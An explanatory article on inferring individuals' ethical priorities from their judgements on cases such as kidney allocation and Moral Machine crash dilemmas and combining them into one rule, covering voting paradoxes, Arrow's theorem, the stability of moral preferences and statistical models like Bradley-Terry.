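# Learning people's ethical principles from data and combining them into one decision rule

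## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Learning a person's ethical principles from data means using their verdicts on example cases to infer how much each morally relevant fact counts for them. Combining those principles means turning the inferred priorities of many people, who often disagree, into one rule that decides cases nobody has judged. Researchers have tried this for organ allocation, food donation and how a self-driving car should act in an unavoidable crash. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a model on people's choices between its answers.

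Designers turn to data because nobody has a finished list of ethical principles to program in. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes the lack of a formal specification of correct ethical principles as arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions. *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (Conitzer, 2024) points out that logic and strategic decision-making have well-defined mathematical frameworks, while moral reasoning has none that is broadly accepted. But people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can spell it out, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes in a survey of work on language models. A designer can therefore ask people to judge cases and infer the principles from their judgments.

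### Origin of the idea

*Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) considers groups of humans and machines that must make decisions together, for instance in health care. Each member has preferences over the outcomes, and a rule combines them. Greene and colleagues worried that a rule based only on preferences might pick an outcome that violates an ethical principle. They asked whether the principles could be modelled as the preferences of an extra "dummy" member of the group or needed separate treatment. They leaned towards separate treatment, with hard constraints for the basic ethical laws, and hoped to find part of the answer in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They also saw that the theory would need adapting, because it had mostly dealt with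 many voters and a few candidates, whereas an AI system may face far more options than there are voters, each a combination of features.

A year later, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) proposed a more concrete approach in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*. They would describe dilemmas by their morally relevant features, ask people for judgements and train a model on the answers. Where people disagree, they suggested, designers could adopt the values of one person or group, keep only the values that everyone shares, or combine them by "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives". They mentioned voting only briefly, in a parenthesis, and their position paper had no experiments. Noothigattu and colleagues turned the voting idea into a working system, using answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral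 Machine website.

### Three people and two patients

A feature is a morally relevant property of an option, recorded as a number. For a car about to crash, Conitzer and colleagues suggest the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. For deciding who gets a kidney, they suggest the chance that the patient's body rejects it and how urgently the patient needs it. The list is open to dispute even in a domain as narrow as kidney allocation. Conitzer and colleagues ask, for example, whether it matters that one candidate has made a large donation to medical research and the other has not.

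Suppose a hospital has one organ, two patients and two features. Patient A would gain 2 decades of life and has waited 1 year. Patient B would gain 1 decade and has waited 4 years. Three people, Ana, Ben and Cal, have answered enough questions about other patients for a program to estimate how much each of them counts the two features. The estimate for one person is a list of numbers, one per feature, known as a weight vector. To score a patient, the program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

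score = (weight on decades gained × decades gained) + (weight on years waited × years waited)

| Person | Weights (decades gained, years waited) | Score of A | Score of B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (6, 1) | 12 + 1 = 13 | 6 + 4 = 10 | A, by 3 |
| Ben | (2, 1) | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | B, by 1 |
| Cal | (2, 1) | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | B, by 1 |

The rate of exchange between features is the important part of a weight vector. Ana values a decade of life as much as 6 years of waiting, while Ben and Cal value it as much as only 2. Patient A is ahead by one decade of life gained and behind by three years of waiting, so anyone whose rate is above 3 prefers A and anyone whose rate is below 3 prefers B. The size of a single weight means little because it depends on the units. If the hospital had recorded life gained in years instead of decades, Ana's weight of 6 would have been 0.6,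 even though her views were the same.

Linear social choice is the setting in which each person's preferences are weighted sums of the same features. The name comes from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), where the options are candidates with feature vectors and the aim is to find a single weight vector for the whole group.

Two of the three people favour B, but Ana's margin is larger than Ben's and Cal's combined. We can't tell from the table whether the majority or the size of the margins should determine which patient the group chooses.

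### Four stages, and what each can lose

The whole process has four stages: collecting judgements, learning a model of each person, combining the models and applying the result to new cases.

If designers leave a detail out of a dilemma's description when they collect the data, it cannot be recovered later. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a runaway train that will kill one person unless somebody diverts it towards another. A game tree represents the two actions identically, because each leads to exactly one death. Many people see a great difference between killing and letting die, but the tree includes that difference only if someone labels one of the actions as passive. A pairwise comparison, which asks which of two options a person would choose, also leaves out how strongly the person felt about the choice. The wording and order of the questions can change the answers too, so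 a preference in the data may come more from the questionnaire than from the person.

Learning represents each person by a formula, and some people's principles don't fit the formula. A weighted sum assumes that each feature contributes separately, but Greene and colleagues remark that this often fails in practice because features interact. For example, no pair of weights can express the principle that waiting time matters only when two patients would gain about the same amount of life. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) contains a more extreme case, in which a weighted sum can produce only two of the six possible rankings of three options. This happens, for example, when three patients differ only in age. The weights can rank them from youngest to oldest or from oldest to youngest, so no weights can represent a person who would put the middle one first.

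Combining three models into one discards their disagreement, so the result no longer shows that Ana dissented, or by how much. This loss is easy to overlook in the usual training of language models, because the method assumes there was no real disagreement. As Halpern and colleagues explain, it treats the people who rate answers as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

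The application stage then extends the rule to cases unlike those in the data. Halpern and colleagues count three such extensions for a language model: to answers nobody rated, to prompts nobody tried, and from the raters to everybody else. No human has judged these new cases, so an error from an earlier stage can go unnoticed.

Designers can merge the models once, in advance, and apply the merged rule to every later case. They can also keep the models separate and take a new vote among them on each case, which is known as virtual democracy.

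### Voting on rankings

Any weight vector gives each available option a score, and sorting the options by score ranks them. A voting rule takes one ranking from each person and returns a choice or a ranking for the group.

Majority vote is the obvious rule for two options, and here it picks B by two votes to one. With three or more options, majority votes on each pair may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose we add urgency as a third feature and compare three patients, P, Q and R, who are alike except that P is one unit ahead on life gained, Q on waiting and R on urgency. If three people give these features the weights (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3), their rankings are P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q. Two of the three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. These majority preferences form a cycle, a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

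The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, avoids circles by adding up points. An option gets one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. The two methods can disagree even when the majority is free of cycles, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* with 21 voters and four options, here renamed W to Z:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
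|---|---|
| 3 | W, X, Y, Z |
| 5 | W, Y, X, Z |
| 7 | X, Z, Y, W |
| 6 | Y, X, Z, W |

Y beats every rival head-to-head, W by 13 votes to 8, X by 11 to 10 and Z by 14 to 7. But the Borda count gives X 44 points and Y 38, because X loses to Y by just one vote and all 21 voters rank X above Z. W has the most first places, with eight, but 13 voters put it last. Condorcet would have elected Y and Borda would have elected X, and both positions still have defenders.

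### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule does better. Instead of testing rules one at a time, he wrote down conditions that a good rule should meet and looked for rules that meet them. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
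- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone ranks one option strictly above another, the result does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences become the group's whatever the others think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.

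Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five when there are more than two options, so anyone who combines rankings has to choose which to give up.

Pairwise majority voting violates social ordering, as the cycle shows, and the Borda count violates independence. Suppose two more patients join A and B on the waiting list. Patient C would gain 2 decades and has not waited at all; patient D would gain 1.5 decades and has waited 1.5 years. Ana scores them 12 and 10.5, which places both between A and B. Ben and Cal each score C 4 and D 4.5, below both A and B. When only A and B were on the list, B led by 2 Borda points to 1. Now A collects 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points and B collects 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. The organ goes to A instead of B, even though nobody has changed how they rank A against B and neither newcomer comes close to winning.

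When preferences come from weight vectors, the condition of unrestricted domain may not hold, because the features rule out some combinations of rankings. With two features and positive weights on both, people differ only in the rate at which they trade one feature for the other. If we order people by this rate, the preference between any two patients flips at most once along the line. If the number of people is odd, the person in the middle therefore agrees with the majority on every pair, so the majority's preferences cannot cycle. With a third feature, cycles can occur again, as P, Q and R show. The economist Duncan Black proved a similar result in 1948 for voters who each have an ideal point on a common scale and like options less the further they lie from it.

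### Why scores allow what rankings do not

Arrow's rules take only rankings as input. Rankings are ordinal information, which means they give the order of the options but not the distances between them. Arrow chose this deliberately, because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. A learned weight vector seems to provide more information. Ana's 13 and 10 look cardinal, meaning that the size of the gap between them matters, and numbers of that kind seem reasonable to add across people.

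Whether adding the margins is meaningful depends on the scale of each person's weights. If we divide both of Ana's weights by 3, to (2, ⅓), she still ranks every possible pair of patients as before, but her margin for A falls from 3 to 1. The total for A is then 1 instead of 3, while the total for B is still 2, so the outcome flips. A majority vote or a Borda count would give the same result as before, because both use only the rankings. Cardinal scores alone therefore do not avoid Arrow's theorem. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains unless the scores are also comparable between people.

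Which methods make sense for combining people's scores depends on how those scores can be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two relevant kinds of comparability. If one unit of score means the same for everyone, it makes sense to add the scores and choose the option with the highest total, as utilitarians do. If the levels are comparable, so that we can tell whether Ana's 10 is higher or lower than Ben's 6, it makes sense to choose the option whose lowest score is highest, a rule called maximin. Neither rule is justified if the scores are ordinal, meaning they only show how each person ranks the options, and can't be compared between people.

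There is also a theoretical argument for adding individual scores. It comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) relies on it. If the group's preferences over uncertain prospects obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's score must be a weighted sum of the individual scores. The theorem does not determine how much each person counts in that sum, which is what rescaling Ana's weights changes.

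Most of this theory concerns welfare, and it applies imperfectly to moral judgements. Ana is not one of the patients, so her score of 13 measures how strong she thinks A's claim is, not how much she benefits. Maximin, applied to such scores, would protect the judge who rates the outcome lowest rather than the patient who fares worst.

A middle way is to have people grade options as good, acceptable or poor, and then rank the options by their median grade. If people mean the same thing by those words and their number is odd, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting. But if one person's "acceptable" may be another's "poor", the grades hold no more information than rankings do.

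## Asking people for moral judgements

Most researchers who want to learn someone's moral weights use forced pairwise comparisons, which are easy to answer but don't let the person say "undecided". A designer who relies on these choices assumes that people would answer the same way next week, that they have an answer to give, and that their verdicts on single cases reveal what they want from the rule as a whole. Studies since 2024 have cast doubt on all three assumptions.

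### Crash dilemmas and kidney patients

The Moral Machine is the best-known collection of such answers. It is a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Each session has 13 scenarios in which the car can stay on course or swerve, and the choice determines which characters die. The 20 character types include a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal, a homeless person, a dog and a cat. The scenarios also vary the number of characters on each side, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Edmond Awad and colleagues, who ran the site, reported in *Nature* in 2018 that they had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

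This is a huge amount of data about people as a whole, but it includes very little about any one visitor. Thirteen answers are too few to show how a person ranks twenty character types. The data also don't show whether visitors who leave after one session would decide the same cases the same way again.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, took the opposite approach, questioning a few people many times. In the larger of their two studies, participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had five features: years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weekly hours of work possible after the transplant, and degree of obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs were random, but six appeared twice in every session.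 The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features to disguise the repetition. They recruited 82 people online and analysed the 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

### How often people change their answers

Three of the six repeated pairs were easy. In one pair, both patients would gain ten years of life and neither had dependents, but one patient had waited seven years and the other only a year. The patient who had waited longer could also work longer hours and was of normal weight, while the other was morbidly obese. Participants favored the longer-waiting patient in 99.5% of their choices.

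Participants disagreed about the other three pairs. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependent, had waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited 3 years, could work 40 hours a week and was obese. Participants gave the kidney to the first patient 52.9% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times a person chose the option they usually chose for that pair. Stability averaged over 99% for the easy pairs and 86% to 88% for the contested ones. In the smaller study, which had 19 participants and different features, it was just under 90% for the only pair that really divided people. People therefore departed from their usual answer on contested pairs 10% to 14% of the time, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. Boerstler and colleagues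 also cite earlier research on dilemmas like the runaway train, in which 8% to 20% of people reversed their verdict.

These stability figures sound better than they are, because the lowest possible score is 50%. A participant who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would average about 59%. For the contested pair above, the published average and spread imply that two randomly chosen answers from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time.

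The average also hides large differences between people. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. On the contested pairs, some people always made the same choice and others split their choices almost evenly.

The best predictor of stability was how close the decision was for the participant. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights, used them to score both patients, and found that stability on the contested pairs rose with the gap between the scores (a correlation of 0.43). Some of that correlation may be built in, because the weights came partly from the same repeated answers, but it fits the response times. On the contested pair above, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause of the instability. Complexity isn't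 a good explanation either, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five features and still had 99% stability.

Close calls are also the cases that a fitted model depends on most. Ben, in the earlier example, narrowly preferred patient B, which showed that he values a decade of life at less than 3 years of waiting. If he had chosen A on another day, the model would have put that value above 3 years. An easy pair would have produced a stable answer but revealed almost nothing about his weights, because nearly any plausible weights lead to the same choice.

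Boerstler and colleagues tested how much this matters for a whole model by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions on all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of the pairs. Part of the disagreement arises because each session provided only 60 answers. When the researchers generated answers to the same questions from a fixed rule applied without error, the resulting models still made the same prediction for only 88.6% of the pairs. More than half of the disagreement would therefore have appeared even if the participants had been perfectly consistent.

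Models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, and Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves so little more than with others. But they fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, and the models of the same person to only one session each. This makes the same-person models noisier, so the real gap is probably wider than the six percentage points they measured. The study also had few participants, who were mostly American and had nothing at stake, so doctors or kidney patients might be more or less consistent.

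A changed answer need not be a mistake. Somebody who changed their mind after thinking harder about dependents would want a designer to use the new answers and drop the old ones. If the person was just tired, it would be better to average all the answers. In the 2025 paper *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked more than 400 people kidney allocation questions over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated cases between 6% and 20% of the time, and models' predictions of their answers got worse over time. Constant noise would not cause such a decline, so some people's views had probably shifted. But the designer can't tell from a list of choices whether a person shifted for a good reason, and needs to know that before deciding which answers to keep.

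### Choosing the next question

People get tired of answering questions, so designers try to ask as few as possible. Active learning uses the answers so far to choose the next question, so that each answer is as informative as possible.

Suppose patients differ in two features, and we know only that a person values a decade of life at between 0 and 8 years of waiting. Every pair of patients has a break-even rate, which was 3 for patients A and B. If we start with a pair that breaks even at 4, the answer rules out half of the range. The next pair should break even at 2 or 6, depending on the answer. After five questions, the remaining range is a quarter of a year wide. Random pairs are less efficient because many break even outside the remaining range, where we already know the answer.

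A wrong answer to a close question does little harm to this search. If the person's true rate is 3.9 and they answer the first question as if it were above 4, the search will still end close to 4. A change of mind does more harm. If their rate is 6 when they answer the first question and they later settle on 2, a search that treats the first answer as final can never go below 4.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, found much the same pattern in simulations with up to 50 questions and between 3 and 15 features. They compared two methods with asking random questions. One always picks a comparison that is nearly tied under the current model. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks how probable different preferences are and picks the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty most.

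| Behaviour of the simulated person | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Has fixed weights but errs on close calls | The Bayesian method is better, even with a lot of noise |
| Draws slightly different weights for every question | No better in almost all settings |
| Changes weights early, with 5 features | The Bayesian method is better again within 10 to 20 questions |
| Changes weights after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | Often no better, sometimes worse |
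| Uses if-then rules that a weighted sum can't express | About the same, or slightly better with many features |
| Uses features missing from the description | The advantage shrinks as more features are missing |

These tests involved no human participants. The participants in the kidney study seem to have been inconsistent in several ways at once. They wavered on close calls, which the Bayesian method can handle, but their models also differed between sessions, which may be harder to deal with. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to early answers, but acknowledge that such remedies usually require the designer to know what kind of instability to expect.

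### Priorities about the whole rule

Even perfectly stable answers can leave out something that matters to a person. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) points out that people have priorities about how a rule should behave overall. They may want each group to get a proportionate share of the benefits, nobody to end up with too little, or two patients who differ only in race to receive the same treatment. Whether a decision serves such a priority depends on what the rule does in other cases.

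Their simplest example has two goods and two recipients. Suppose a food bank has one delivery on Monday and another on Tuesday, and two pantries, E and F, could use either. Dana, who is answering the questions, cares mostly about equality but is slightly loyal to E because her sister runs it. We give equality a weight of 0.9 and loyalty 0.1. A rule scores 1 for equality if each pantry gets a delivery and 0 if one gets both. Its loyalty score is the share of deliveries that go to E.

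| Monday, Tuesday | Equality | Loyalty | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, E | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| E, F | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| F, E | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| F, F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now somebody asks Dana which pantry should get Monday's delivery. Equality favours E if F is getting Tuesday's delivery, and favours F by the same amount if E is getting it. She isn't told which pantry gets Tuesday's, so equality gives her no reason to prefer either answer. Loyalty favours E in both cases, so she picks E, and she picks E for Tuesday for the same reason. A program that learns from her answers will infer that she cares only about her sister's pantry and will send it both deliveries. By her own priorities, that rule scores 0.10, when another rule would have scored 0.95.

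Asking more questions of this kind doesn't help. Flanigan and Si prove that when the evidence balances like this, the answers are compatible with any weight on equality from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A larger hidden weight on equality only reduces the weight on Dana's other priorities, so her answers look like those of a somewhat noisier person with no interest in equality.

In other cases the priority does affect the answers, but the program learns the wrong rule from them. Suppose Dana's only priority is now that E should get 60% of the deliveries and F 40%. We can measure how far a rule misses these targets by squaring each pantry's deviation and adding the squares. Splitting the deliveries gives 0.02, sending both to E gives 0.32 and sending both to F gives 0.72. If F is getting Tuesday's delivery, giving Monday's to E instead of F lowers this sum by 0.70. If E is getting Tuesday's,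 giving Monday's to F instead of E lowers it by only 0.30. If Dana averages over the two possibilities, she will answer E for both days. The program will again send everything to E, although splitting the deliveries is much closer to what she wants.

The proofs assume that Dana treats every possible behaviour of the rest of the rule alike. A real person might instead remember that F got last week's delivery and choose E for the sake of equality. Her answer would then contain some information about equality, but nobody could separate it from her loyalty without knowing what she had in mind. Including recent deliveries in the question would partly help. Flanigan and Si instead propose asking people to describe their priorities in words and using those descriptions to interpret their comparisons, but they have not yet tested the idea.

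### When one person's priorities conflict

A person can also be unable to decide a single case because their priorities favor different options. To represent this, Flanigan and Si add up the support for each option separately. Each priority contributes its weight multiplied by the size of the relevant difference between the options. If the combined support for both options is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the combined support is high enough but one option's lead is too small a fraction of it, the person is in conflict.

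Suppose Dana is comparing kidney patients G and H, with all features on a scale from 0 to 1. Her weights are 0.5 for life gained, 0.4 for waiting time and 0.1 for hours of work, and both thresholds are 0.25.

| Difference between the patients | Support for G | Support for H | G's lead | Dana's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G is ahead by 0.8 on life gained, H by 0.9 on waiting | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | In conflict |
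| G is ahead by 0.4 on hours of work | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | Indifferent |
| G is ahead by 0.8 on life gained | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | Prefers G |

In the top row, the lead of 0.04 is only about 5% of the total support of 0.76, so Dana is torn. In the middle row, Dana has very little to be torn about.

The usual way of modelling forced answers can't distinguish these two situations. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person chooses an option is the logistic function of its score advantage. This function is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. With the noise level from Flanigan and Si's simulations, the model gives Dana a 60% chance of choosing G in both the top and middle rows. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and related models are the special case of their model in which both thresholds are zero and no priority depends on how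 the rule treats other cases.

There is some evidence that people feel torn. Flanigan and Si searched transcripts from an earlier study in which 20 people talked through three kidney decisions each. One participant had to choose between 10 more years for a patient with a dependent and 20 more years for a patient without, and said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 interviews, but they counted hedging as a sign, and people often hedge when they talk. Stronger evidence is that 8 of the 20 showed such signs in at least two of their three decisions.

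Flanigan and Si then simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose anyway. They created 40 artificial people with random weights on five features. When undecided, these people either tossed a coin, went by their most important relevant feature or chose the patient most like themselves. The program estimated their weights as if all their answers followed the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and its estimates were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error.

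The decisions based on those weights were much better than this suggests. On average, they lost 0.5% of the value at stake when people tossed a coin, 1.1% when they went by their top feature and 2.6% when they favoured patients like themselves. The worst decisions lost 21%, 17% and 39%, respectively. An average loss of 2.6% might be acceptable for a food bank that makes thousands of small decisions, but the worst case matters more to a patient waiting for a kidney.

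The program learned faster in further simulations where people could answer "undecided". If Ana chooses patient A over patient B, we learn only that she values a decade of life at more than 3 years of waiting. If she can't decide, we learn that she values it at near 3 years, which is often more useful.

With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights, which can be as large as 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. When an idealised person always made a choice, exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the error after 100 questions was 0.16. Throwing away the undecided answers, as a researcher might naturally do, gave an error of 0.34, because it removes the close calls and so biases the remaining data. Letting people specify whether they were torn or indifferent made almost no difference. Forced choices gave a smaller error only when indecision was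 extremely common, and then only because indecision did not affect the idealised person.

These results probably overstate the benefit. The artificial people reported indecision according to the same model that the program used to interpret their answers, whereas real people might press "undecided" to avoid thinking. The program also chose its questions by active learning, and Flanigan and Si warn that the gains may be smaller with random questions. An "undecided" button would not help with Dana's pantries, since these simulations included only priorities that apply case by case. Repeating the ten-session kidney study with such a button would help show how much of the instability comes from forcing people to choose.

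### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

The United States now allocates lungs with a score that adds up weighted attributes of each patient, and officials are considering the same approach for hearts. To set the weights, they ask stakeholders to compare patient attributes. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) changed what people compare, because they think people should be asked about the ends of allocation rather than the means.

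In their study, participants compared the overall results of pairs of hypothetical allocation policies. A policy has to balance considerations such as patients' outcomes after a transplant, deaths on the waiting list, geographic ease and equity. The results did not have to be achievable, because the purpose was to learn how people trade one goal against another. On average, each participant needed about 40 comparisons.

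The method for choosing questions resembles the guessing game above, but with more dimensions. Each answer rules out part of the space of possible weights, and the next question cuts through the middle of what is left. A slower procedure then takes over, which provably converges on the person's weights if the answers contain no errors. Zilberstein and colleagues assume that people's preferences are weighted sums, partly because they prove that, without some such restriction, the number of questions needed could grow exponentially with the number of goals. They also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, and none of the models predicted people's choices better than the weighted sum did.

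The researchers combined the participants' weights into a single function that scores the results of any policy. They then used an optimisation algorithm to search for a policy for allocating hearts with a high score. Participants therefore said what they wanted the system to achieve, but never decided which patient should get a heart. The policy reached 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current American policy.

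This approach would solve Dana's problem with the pantries. If she were asked to choose between one delivery for each pantry and two for E, she would immediately pick the even split. Equality is a property of the policy's results, so it can be one of the features she compares.

But the approach only works for priorities that somebody has turned into a measurable result. A person may believe that a patient's criminal record should never count, whatever effect ignoring it has on survival or waiting times. That belief is about how the system decides, so comparing results would miss it unless the designers added a measure for it. The gap between 95% and 66% also depends on the learned weights being right. It shows how well each policy scores under those weights, and nobody designed the current policy to maximise that score.

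## Learning one person's moral weights

Once a person has judged enough cases, a program has to find the weights that best explain the answers. People sometimes contradict themselves, so there may be no weights that agree with every choice. The program therefore needs a model that gives the probability of each answer under any given weights.

### From scores to probabilities

In symbols, the weighted sum that gives an option x its score is u(x) = w · x. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the score advantage of x over y into the chance that the person chooses x:

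P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))))

Ben's score for patient B is 1 higher than his score for A, so the model gives him a 73% chance of choosing B. Ana's score for A is 3 higher than her score for B, so she has a 95% chance of choosing A.

The Thurstone-Mosteller model starts from a story about perception. Whenever people look at an option, they perceive its score plus some random error, and they choose whichever option seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the formula becomes:

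P(x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and s is the spread of the difference between the two errors. If the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, the same reasoning leads to the Bradley-Terry formula.

The two models are hard to tell apart in practice. With s set to 1.7, the Thurstone-Mosteller model gives Ben a 72% chance and Ana 96%. The models differ mainly on very unlikely answers. The chance that a person picks an option that trails by 8 is 1 in 3,000 under Bradley-Terry and less than 1 in 700,000 under Thurstone-Mosteller. One accidental answer to an easy question can therefore distort the Thurstone-Mosteller weights much more than the Bradley-Terry weights.

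Both models assume that each option has one score, regardless of which option it is compared with. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, worked out what this requires of a person's choices. The order in which the options appear must make no difference. The chance of choosing x over z must follow from the chances of choosing x over y and y over z. Under Bradley-Terry, for instance, someone who chooses x over y 73% of the time and y over z 73% of the time must choose x over z 88% of the time. A third, technical condition is that every probability between 0 and 1 occurs for some pair. Treating the score as a weighted sum is a further assumption.

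### Finding the weights

The program compares two candidate weight vectors by calculating how probable each makes the person's answers. Suppose Ana has answered three questions, and in each, one patient would gain ten more years of life than the other, who has waited longer.

| Extra waiting time of the other patient | Ana's choice | Probability with weights (6, 1) | Probability with weights (2, 1) |
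|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Longer life | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 5 years | Longer life | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 8 years | Longer wait | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| All three answers together | | 0.61 | 0.013 |

The bottom row is the product of the rows above it, and statisticians call it the likelihood of the weights. The weights (6, 1) make Ana's answers almost 50 times as probable as Ben's weights do. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the weights with the highest likelihood. In practice, programs maximise the logarithm of the likelihood, which is a sum instead of a product and is highest at the same weights.

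But the likelihood of these three answers has no peak. Doubling the weights to (12, 2) raises it from 0.61 to 0.86, and larger multiples bring it as close to 1 as we like. This always happens when some weights fit every answer, because scaling them up makes the same choices more probable. The estimate is finite only when no set of weights fits all the person's answers.

The overall size of the fitted weights therefore depends on how consistently the person answers. Dividing Ana's weights by 3, as we did earlier, would lower her chance of choosing A over B from 95% to 73%. Her answers alone don't show whether those smaller weights mean that she cares less about the decision or that she was distracted. If a later step adds up people's margins, a distracted participant could lose influence for reasons unrelated to their moral views.

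### Too few answers for separate fits

Each visitor to the Moral Machine answers only 13 questions, but a reasonable model of its dilemmas needs about 18 weights. When there are fewer questions than weights, and no comparison is a combination of the others, some set of weights will fit any answers perfectly. This is true even if the person chose by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the weights describe the person's principles.

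A hierarchical Bayesian model is a compromise between fitting each person separately, for which there is too little data, and pooling everyone's answers, which would give everyone the same weights. It assumes that each person's weights come from a distribution that describes their group, and it estimates that distribution and the individual weights together. Each person's estimate then depends on their own answers and on the weights typical of their group.

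Take the number of years of waiting that a person considers equal to a decade of life. Suppose that in Ana's group this rate averages 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Ana's own answers suggest a rate of 6, but she has given so few that the estimate has a standard error of 2. The model weights each number by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its spread:

(1 × 2 + 0.25 × 6) / (1 + 0.25) = 2.8

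The break-even rate for patients A and B is 3, so the model now predicts that Ana would choose B, when she would actually choose A. If she answered about 16 times as many questions, the standard error would fall to about 0.5, the estimate would rise to 5.2, and the model would correctly predict A.

This pull towards the group reduces the average error, because most people who look extreme after a dozen answers really are closer to the average. But it makes the estimates less accurate for people like Ana, whose views are unusual. If a designer then combines the fitted models by voting, the votes will leave out some of the dissent.

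### A hierarchical model of the Moral Machine

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied this method to the crash dilemmas. They described each outcome with 24 counts, covering the 20 types of character as well as circumstances such as how many pedestrians were crossing on a red light. They then converted these counts into 18 more abstract features. A female doctor, for example, counts towards both "female" and "doctor", so an answer about her also gives information about other women and other doctors.

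A person's score for an outcome is the weighted sum of its features, and the chance that they tell the car to swerve is the logistic function of the difference between the scores for swerving and staying on course. Each person's 18 weights come from a normal distribution with an average for every feature and correlations between the weights. People who place a high value on saving infants probably place a high value on saving pregnant women too, so the program can use one of these weights to estimate the other.

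For their main test, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 randomly chosen visitors. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the hierarchical model and three simpler ones to each person's first eight answers, and compared how well the models predicted the remaining five.

| Simpler model | What it leaves out | What the comparison was meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
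| One weight per character, the same for everyone | Abstract features, individual differences and the group distribution | Against shared feature weights: the value of abstract features |
| One weight per abstract feature, the same for everyone | Individual differences | Against the hierarchical model: the value of individual weights |
| Separate feature weights for each person | Any link between people | Against the hierarchical model: the value of learning from the group |

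As the samples grew, the hierarchical model and both models with shared weights predicted better. The model with separate weights did not improve, because other people's answers have no effect on it. Kim and colleagues concluded that abstraction, individual weights and the group structure each contributed to accuracy. But the hierarchical model is also the only one that learns correlations between weights, so the last two comparisons can't show how much of the gain comes from the correlations.

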